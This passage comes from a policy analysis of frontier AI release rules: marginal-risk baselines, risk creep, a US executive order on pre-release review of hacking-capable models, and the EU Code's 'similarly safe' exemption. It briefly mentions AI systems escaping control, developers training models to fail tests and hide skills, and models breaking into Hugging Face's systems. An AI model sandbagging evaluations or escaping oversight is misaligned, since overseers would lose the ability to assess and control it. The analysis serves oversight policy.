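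Williams and colleagues think that comparing a model with a competitor's is least plausible when the danger is an AI system escaping human control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two models with independent risks have about a 2% chance between them. Escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. The second developer cannot argue that harm from its model would have happened anyway, because in most cases the first model would not have caused it.

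### How small increases build up

Even if every company judged its own contribution correctly, risk creep could make the total risk very large. Suppose each release is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk that existed just before it. Ten releases could then raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

| Releases so far | Increase from the latest release | Total increase since before the first |
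|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% |

The permitted increase grows with each release because each 10% applies to a larger total. The first release may add 10% of the original risk, and the tenth nearly 24%. Four companies that each released three models a year would reach ten releases in under a year. No company would have broken the rule, and possibly none would have noticed how far the total had risen.

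A company could also easily avoid a per-release limit. If its model adds 20%, it could release a weaker version first and the full version a month later, keeping each step under 10%. A limit on the total would be harder to evade. If the regulator capped the total increase at 50% over the original level, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. That would be hard on the fifth developer, which may be no more careless than the first. The regulator could require all five to strengthen their safeguards, to avoid rewarding whoever launched first, but it would need authority over models already on the market.

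Comparing with rivals can also make a very large danger look small. Suppose three developers are each building a system with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The probability that none of the systems causes one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the total risk is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the risk from the other two is still 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 3.2 percentage points.

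Those three small contributions add up to 9.6 points, while the total risk is 99.2%. Each developer's calculation leaves out most of the risk because it takes the other two developers as given. The calculation is much less misleading when the risks are smaller. If each system had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total would be about 3%, and one developer stopping would remove nearly a third of it. Marginal risk relative to rivals is therefore least informative when several developers are each taking a very large risk. The problem is worse if the systems share a flaw and would all fail together, because any one developer's marginal risk could then be zero.

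A single developer may have no better option than to treat its rivals' conduct as fixed, but a regulator with authority over all three companies can stop them all, which reduces the risk from 99.2% to zero. It should therefore not accept one company's conduct as an excuse for another's. This suggests that a regulator's baseline should include the models it cannot control, such as foreign ones already available for download, and that the regulator should treat the companies it can control as a group.

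Without such a regulator, companies can try to make their promises depend on each other, as Anthropic has tried to do by committing to match competitors that have all contained catastrophic risk. But this commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive developer could prevent it from taking effect. The old clauses were also vulnerable to a single developer, since one careless company could give all the rest a reason to relax.

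### Reporting against two baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing their model's risk to a world without modern AI or to the world with today's models. It also urges them to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A stricter rule could require both comparisons. In the example of ten releases, the developer of the tenth would have to report that risk is 10% higher than with existing models and 159% higher than without AI. A regulator could use the first figure to decide about this release and the second to judge whether releases as a whole have added too much risk.

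Some companies already consider both a model's absolute risk and its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI to decide which need special review, and it considers rivals' models when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, it also compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But neither company promises a figure for each kind of risk that readers could compare from one release to the next.

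Risk in a world without AI will become harder to estimate over time, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed in the past could hold back a company whose rivals ignore it. These are good reasons not to block a model automatically when it compares badly with an older baseline, but weaker reasons to leave that comparison out of a report, since even a rough estimate could show that total risk had doubled.

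European transport regulators use a different comparison called GAMAB, a French acronym meaning "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues say it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. For a railway, "globally" means that engineers may accept more risk in one part of the system if they reduce it enough elsewhere to keep the whole at least as safe.

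GAMAB differs from the competitor clauses in two ways. First, it compares a new system with the state of the art, so the standard rises as designs improve, whereas a competitor clause lets a company compare itself with the least careful developer. Second, it compares the safety of one system with that of another and does not measure how much harm the new system adds to the world's total. This works when a new train replaces an old one, but AI models often add to those already in use, so a model as safe as its best predecessor could still increase total harm by reaching more people. A regulator adapting the rule would need to check total harm separately. The European Union's code of practice for AI has its own comparison rule, the test of a "similarly safe or safer" model.

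### Open-weight models as the baseline

The case for taking a rival's model into account is strongest when the rival has published its weights, because no regulator can then withdraw it. The models are also easier to compare, because anyone can test the open one without its developer's filters obscuring what it can do. If an open-weight model matched a closed one at every dangerous task, and attackers could run it cheaply, keeping the closed model off the market would do little to prevent misuse.

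Rules against the theft of model weights are the clearest example. A criminal gains little from stealing Google's weights if he can download equally capable ones. Google therefore allows itself to lower the security it recommends for a model that has no meaningful advantage over public models with weaker security. This reasoning holds only if the models are close on the tasks that matter to an attacker, such as writing exploits. A closed model could have similar average scores to public ones on general benchmarks and still be much better at those tasks.

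Such comparisons were originally used mostly to assess open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for judging whether these models added risk beyond what closed models and other technology already posed. Analysts would describe a specific threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence that an open model made things worse. They would also state their assumptions and consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and his colleagues found that most studies of misuse at the time were too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added.

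The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, took a similar approach that July. It reported that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government monitor their capabilities and prepare to act, possibly with restrictions, if the risks grew. Both documents supported restricting openness only with evidence that it added danger. That standard was sensible when open models were far less capable, but it does not settle what to do about models that can write exploits.

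The developer of an open-weight model can argue that the public already has access to equally capable closed models, and the developer of a closed model can argue that anyone can download an open one. A regulator that accepts both arguments will conclude that neither model adds any risk, even though the public may not have had access to such capabilities a year earlier. The open-weight developer's argument is usually weaker, because safeguards may prevent attackers from using much of what the closed model can do. The developer should compare its model without safeguards with what attackers can get from the closed product with safeguards on.

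This is a practical problem because Chinese developers release the leading open-weight models, and US regulators cannot make them hold back a release. The UK AI Security Institute found a five-month gap for DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, and Kimi K2.7 succeeded on the easy tasks in the Amazon report. These results support counting these models as available help for moderately difficult attacks, but not as equals of the best closed models.

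Safeguards are still useful when a competitor is only five months behind. Suppose that in January a closed model gains the ability to find a new class of flaws, and in June an open-weight model catches up. If the closed model's developer restricts that ability to trusted defenders, they have five months to repair the flaws before every attacker can look for them. The regulator could review the restriction in June and lift it if tests confirmed that the open model was equally good. Anthropic's 2024 clause would have allowed the company to relax its safeguards earlier, when a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Relaxing them on a forecast would give defenders less time, and the rival's model might be late or less capable than expected.

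A company that publishes the weights of a near-frontier model also changes the baseline for other developers. Williams and colleagues note that if Meta released a model with fewer safeguards, other companies could lower theirs. Open weights stay in the baseline permanently. A regulator reviewing an open-weight release should therefore count any weakening of other developers' safeguards in response as part of the harm from the release.

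## Executive Order 14409 and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other organisations get them. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't oblige a private company to do anything unless a law already gives the president that power. Just Security points out that this order invokes no such law, so participation is formally voluntary. Within four weeks, though, OpenAI had held back a public launch because officials asked it to.

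### What Section 3 sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a test and a procedure.

The agencies use a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA has the final say after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a supporting role, although its testing body, CAISI, already had voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological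 weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The procedure is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to covered models.

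Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't ban licensing under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves the powers those laws give them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The action went against the spirit of the order but didn't violate its wording.

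### When the 30 days end

The government's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. Much reporting missed this distinction. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* both describe vetting for up to 30 days before public release.

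Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 July. Under the order's wording, officials could start testing on 1 April. Under the version reported in the press, they would start on 1 June, a month after partners received the model and too late to keep a dangerous model away from an unreliable partner.

The difference also affects how far the White House retreated from an earlier draft. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the draft asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. Under the order's 30-day period, the government in the example above would still first see the model 91 days before the public did. The final wording is weaker in one respect, because 30 days is a maximum, while the draft's 90 days was a minimum. The order also sets no length for the partner stage, so a company could release a model to partners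 and the public on the same day.

### Thirteen days of restricted access

On 26 June OpenAI announced three models in its GPT-5.6 series: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners instead, and that OpenAI told officials who the partners were.

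CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

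The framework didn't exist yet, and the agencies had until the start of August to write it. The request also concerned a stage that Section 3 doesn't cover. The order provides for government access before trusted partners receive a model, but officials asked OpenAI to delay the public release after partners already had it. This went beyond the order's procedure, though both sides may have regarded it as a sensible improvisation.

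OpenAI said Sol was below the Critical level for hacking in the company's own safety policy. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI also reported Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. If officials were applying the "Mythos bar" that one of them described to Axios in June, the ExploitBench result would explain their request.

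The public record doesn't show what CAISI found, what finding would have led to a longer delay, or what officials compared the model with. Fable 5, Anthropic's Mythos-class model, returned to the market on 1 July, so for eight days the general public could use it but not OpenAI's new model. That could be reasonable if Fable's safeguards were much stronger, but officials published no comparison of the two.

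OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It described the limited preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. A fortnight's delay for extra testing is easy to justify if the tests could have found something serious, but outsiders can't judge whether it was useful without knowing what the tests were.

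### A framework known from memory

The administration finished the framework by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies on 4 August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even those companies are relying largely on memory.

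The public's information comes from people who were briefed. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that a model is covered if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The document doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. In September, another person told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean".

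During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals ignored. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. This makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

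Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks after the suit, the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

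On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found in response to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of what the government withheld:

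- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
- 28 records from 25 June to 17 September, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The index shows that officials were already clearing partners the day before OpenAI announced its preview, and five weeks before they finished the framework. They chose the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the White House cyber office, so they have a reason to withhold the names.

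It is a poor reason to withhold seven pages describing a procedure. To withhold those pages, the government relies partly on an exemption for classified national security information. But in August a White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the administration doesn't "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, which implied that the framework was not classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November, and by early December 2026 there were no reports that the framework had been released.

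### Open-weight models left out

The order doesn't mention open-weight models. The framework reportedly excludes them and is not to be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that administration officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

There are practical reasons for the exclusion. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer for American review. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Early access for partners also makes less sense for a model that everyone will be able to download.

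But the case for review before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. American companies also publish such models, and some might volunteer them for review. The government currently examines closed models but has no procedure for open ones of equal capability. This gap has done little damage so far because very few open models are near the frontier, but it will become more serious if they catch up.

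Open-weight developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a possible delay, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

### A trigger measured in secret

There are two good reasons to keep a capability test secret. First, developers can train for a public test. A company hoping to avoid review could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Second, a public test may guide attackers. Realistic tasks would show which kinds of system the government considers most exposed, and some might contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

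Both reasons apply mainly to the tasks, less to the threshold and least to the procedure. The NSA could announce, for example, that it will designate any model that matches Mythos Preview on a secret set of exploit-writing tasks. A developer could then compare its model with Mythos Preview on public benchmarks and make a fair guess at whether it would be designated. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made a similar distinction in the Daily Signal. He accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

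Keeping the threshold secret makes planning difficult, because a company that doesn't know it can't tell whether to leave a month free before its first partners get the model. The company can ask the government, but people familiar with the framework told Axios in September that companies still didn't know how to start that process or who would review their models. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

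Outsiders also can't check for mistakes. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A model that would succeed at 55% of such tasks in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 60 and coming under review. A more dangerous model, with a long-run success rate of 65%, has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60 and avoiding review. Repeating the test on fresh tasks would catch many of these errors, as would having an independent statistician review the method. The NSA may do both, but the public can't tell whether it does.

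Secrecy also favours the companies that helped with the draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Semafor noted before the August meeting that companies would find it hard to decide whether to take part if they had not been briefed. More than 25 organisations have asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share the terms of its review (quoted by Semafor).

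The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The benchmark would stay classified, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

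The other repair is to publish criteria for trusted partners. The standards agency NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital or water company could see whether it qualifies. This would require few resources, would not help attackers, and would make favouritism easier to detect.

There is also a good case for outside assessors, though they would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of these centres and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026. In a case involving Anthropic, an assessor from a centre with a different sponsor would be more convincing. Even with both changes, developers would not know what the threshold is.

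### A fixed bar or a moving one

The order doesn't specify whether the threshold is a fixed level of skill or depends on what other models can do. Its wording suggests a test score, which could stay the same for years. The official who spoke of the Mythos bar also seemed to have a fixed level in mind. But the framework's reported condition of "state-of-the-art" capabilities is relative, because the state of the art changes with every major release.

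In this invented example, four developers each release a model in the same year. The fixed rule covers any model that scores 60 or more. The relative rule covers any model that matches or exceeds the best one already available. The last column shows whether a model meets both rules. Requiring both is the most natural reading of the reported definition if "national security risk" means a fixed level of danger.

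| Release | Score | Fixed rule | Relative rule | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, model A | 40 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| April, model B | 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| July, model C | 75 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| October, model D | 70 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Model D is more capable than model B, which the government reviewed six months earlier, but the combined rule would not require a review of D. Skipping the review would make sense if everyone could already use model C without restriction, because D would then add little. It would be a serious mistake if C were available only to vetted partners, or had strong safeguards that D lacked. To use a relative trigger safely, officials would have to look at who can use the leading model and for what.

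A fixed threshold avoids this problem but covers more models each year as other developers catch up. The NSA would eventually be reviewing ordinary products and would have to raise the threshold or shorten most reviews. Shorter reviews would be better, because raising the threshold whenever rivals improve would allow the same risk creep as a relative rule. A comparison with rival models could still make a covered model easier to approve, as in Google's policy.

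### What a covered model has to show

The order sets criteria for which models are covered but no standard for releasing them. It doesn't specify what the developer must demonstrate, what level of risk is acceptable, or what happens if officials are still worried after 30 days. It doesn't mention safeguards, although the decision to release Fable 5 depended on them. It also sets no baseline for comparison, so officials could hold back a model for a capability that rival products already have, or allow its release for the same reason.

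This gap might not matter in a purely voluntary scheme. The government would examine the model, warn the developer and begin repairing its own systems, and the developer would decide whether to release it. Early access is valuable even if it allows only this. The gap matters once the government asks companies to delay, because they then need to know what would satisfy the government.

For now, the published standards are the companies' own. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and that OpenAI's own policy required stronger safeguards as a result. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that the company planned a broad release but would give only a limited group of testers access to the model's full capabilities. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google,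 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

### Too weak on paper, too strong in practice

Critics who find the order too weak point out that companies can decline to take part, and that the order gives officials no power to stop a release by a company that declines. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents, although OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to replace the framework, wants to put a civilian agency in charge whose decisions the public can question.

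Others think the order has in effect created a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on OpenAI. Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute was more positive in June, telling PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction", but he worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen.

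The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case. It argues that the export order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary only in name. It also warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, or delay a model from a company whose rival the president's family had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It objects mainly to unaccountable power, since it would let Congress authorise temporary restrictions with disclosure and review by the courts.

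The evidence for "de facto licensing" is strongest for early access, where the government calls partners "cleared" in its own index. It is weaker for public release, where the public record contains one 13-day delay, which OpenAI accepted, and one recall under a different law. Two cases in one month don't prove a permanent system, and companies may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with officials even without a threat. But after seeing the government take Anthropic's products off the market, a developer would be rash to refuse a request.

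Both groups of critics can therefore be right, because a company willing to risk retaliation can ignore the order, while a cautious one has to treat an official's suggestion as a command. An ordinary licensing law would at least give the cautious company published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose mandatory permits without a statute, but they had no opportunity to do so in the GPT-5.6 case because OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order to overturn.

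## The European Union's test of a “similarly safe or safer” model

Unlike the US government in June 2026, the European Union has a law that sets duties for companies releasing the most capable AI models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires these companies to assess a model's risks, reduce them and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Companies don't have to wait for approval before release. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It lets a company skip some outside checks if its new model is no more dangerous than a suitable existing one.

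### How a model comes under the strictest duties

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company can't easily apply this relative definition during training, when nobody knows how capable the finished model will be. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, a model is therefore presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

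A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company rebut the presumption by arguing, with evidence, that its model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if the company failed to report it, or if it falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific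 panel. The threshold stayed the same in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act.

### Why training compute is a leaky trigger

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a company can calculate it before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. It is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a company can't easily hide a very large training run.

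Compute is an imperfect threshold because it measures an input to a model, and the relation between that input and the model's capabilities keeps changing. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years.

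Over time, the threshold also misses a growing number of dangerous models, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation. If training a model to a certain skill at writing exploits took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and the requirement halved every year, it would take 5 × 10²⁴ by 2028, and a model with that skill would fall below the threshold. Computation used after training doesn't count toward the threshold, although Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt in the UK institute's hacking tests.

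No single threshold can fix both problems. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt many ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission can designate individual models, and companies can rebut the presumption, but these measures can correct errors only if officials have time to examine each case.

The drafting chairs suggested updating the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on capabilities. The Act already requires the Commission to update the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and systemic-risk criteria a lower one. It seems the criteria should come first, because any new compute threshold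 will also go out of date.

A better trigger would have two stages. A fairly low compute threshold would determine which companies must run quick tests, and the results would determine which models come under the full duties. The tests should use fixed scores on hacking and biology tasks. A relative standard, such as Brundage and colleagues' one-year cut-off or the Act's own definition, would let a dangerous model escape the duties once others had overtaken it.

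### From identifying a risk to launching a model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps a company should follow before launch. The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although it is not conclusive proof.

The company must first identify the systemic risks, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others and write scenarios showing how each risk could cause harm.

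It then analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which methods qualify and that experts don't agree on this.

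The company must set its acceptance criteria in advance. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a tier for hacking. A model reaches that tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would then have to protect the weights against most thieves and verify customers' identities before giving them advanced hacking abilities.

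A company must confirm its criteria within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It can revise them later but has to record how and why. These requirements make it harder to loosen the criteria quietly after a bad test result.

Next, the company judges whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and for users getting past the safeguards. One jailbreak therefore needn't make a model unacceptable, unless the company assumed in its case for release that nobody would find one. This standard is more realistic than the one implied by the US government's position on Fable 5.

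If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the company must send the AI Office a report by launch day. It explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment, and supplies its test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the full one, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees all the evidence.

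The company therefore sets its own risk limit and decides whether its model meets it. Officials can challenge the reasoning, but the Code sets no maximum risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models. The Code also defines cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, without specifying whether the baseline is a world without AI or the models already available.

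### What makes a model "similarly safe or safer"

The Code is much more precise about when a company may skip some of its duties. The company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for hacking but not for biological weapons. A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office.
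- The company making the comparison has enough knowledge of its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards, as well as the tools and access it has.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The first condition allows older models that never went through the Code's assessment to serve as reference models. Otherwise, there would have been no reference models at the start. The concession does little harm at the frontier, because a leading new model will usually outscore any model from before July 2025.

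The new model must then pass three tests against the reference:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

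The second test is stricter than comparing averages, because a clear increase on one benchmark is enough to fail it. But quick benchmarks can fail to show real differences, as happened when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum. The Code requires a wide safety margin for such errors but doesn't specify how wide.

A model that passes all three tests for a risk needs no independent external evaluation of that risk before launch. After launch, the company does not have to give independent evaluators free access to study it, or publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also stop sending the AI Office a new report every six months. The company must still run its own tests, decide whether the risks are acceptable, justify the comparison to the AI Office and report serious incidents.

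The comparison thus reduces scrutiny of a release but can't justify the release itself. This is sensible for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because it saves effort. But most of the duties it removes involve outsiders, who are the most likely to notice that the two models aren't equally safe. The company consults them only if it has already decided that the new model is less safe, which leaves the AI Office as the main check.

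It is also unclear whether a similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in capability could add up. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 40 on a hacking benchmark and each successor scores two points more than the last, a difference the company dismisses as minor. The fifth successor would score 50, a quarter more than the only model that outsiders tested. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every reference model to be fully assessed. The Code's wording supports this requirement, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as exempt from parts of it.

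A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that it was more dangerous than its developer thought. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped. Six months is generous, because the new model may well have the same problem as the reference.

### Can a rival's model be the reference?

The Code lets a company use another company's model as a reference, but only if it has sufficient knowledge of that model. Samwald and colleagues assume a company has sufficient knowledge if it developed the model itself or has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the parameters. Competitors are unlikely to share a leading closed model's parameters, which are among their most valuable assets.

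A company could argue that it knows enough without the weights, since the Code doesn't say that these are the only two cases. But it would need a wide safety margin to account for what it didn't know, and developers rarely publish their models' architecture or describe all their safeguards. In practice, the requirement rules out a rival's closed model unless the two companies agree to share a lot of information.

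Open-weight models are easier to examine, but they must also be safe to serve as references. Because Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model in Anthropic's June comparison, came out after July 2025, it could be a reference only if it had been through the full assessment and the AI Office had received a report on it. A carelessly released model can't qualify as a reference under the Code, which is the main difference from company policies that let developers relax their precautions when a competitor is careless.

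Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could produce the outputs in the Amazon report would not have made Fable 5 a similarly safe model under the exemption, which largely excludes comparisons with rivals' models. The finding might still have influenced the company's judgement that the risk was acceptable, because the Code lets companies consider what other models on the market can do when they decide whether to release their own.

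The knowledge requirement favours established companies, which can compare each new model with their own previous ones. A newcomer without a previous model could compare its model with an open-weight one from before July 2025, if it can find out enough about how that model works, but it will more often have to pay for the full outside evaluation.

### Security when a better model is free to download

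The Code uses a different baseline for protecting model weights from theft. Companies must normally be able to withstand, among other threats, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from all the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

| | Similarly safe model | Security exemption |
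|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A safe reference model | Any downloadable model |
| Must the other model be safe? | Yes | No |
| What the company must know | Architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | Enough to compare capabilities |
| What the new model must show | No material increase in the risk | Inferior capabilities |
| What the company can skip | Mainly outside evaluation and some reporting | All the Code's security measures |

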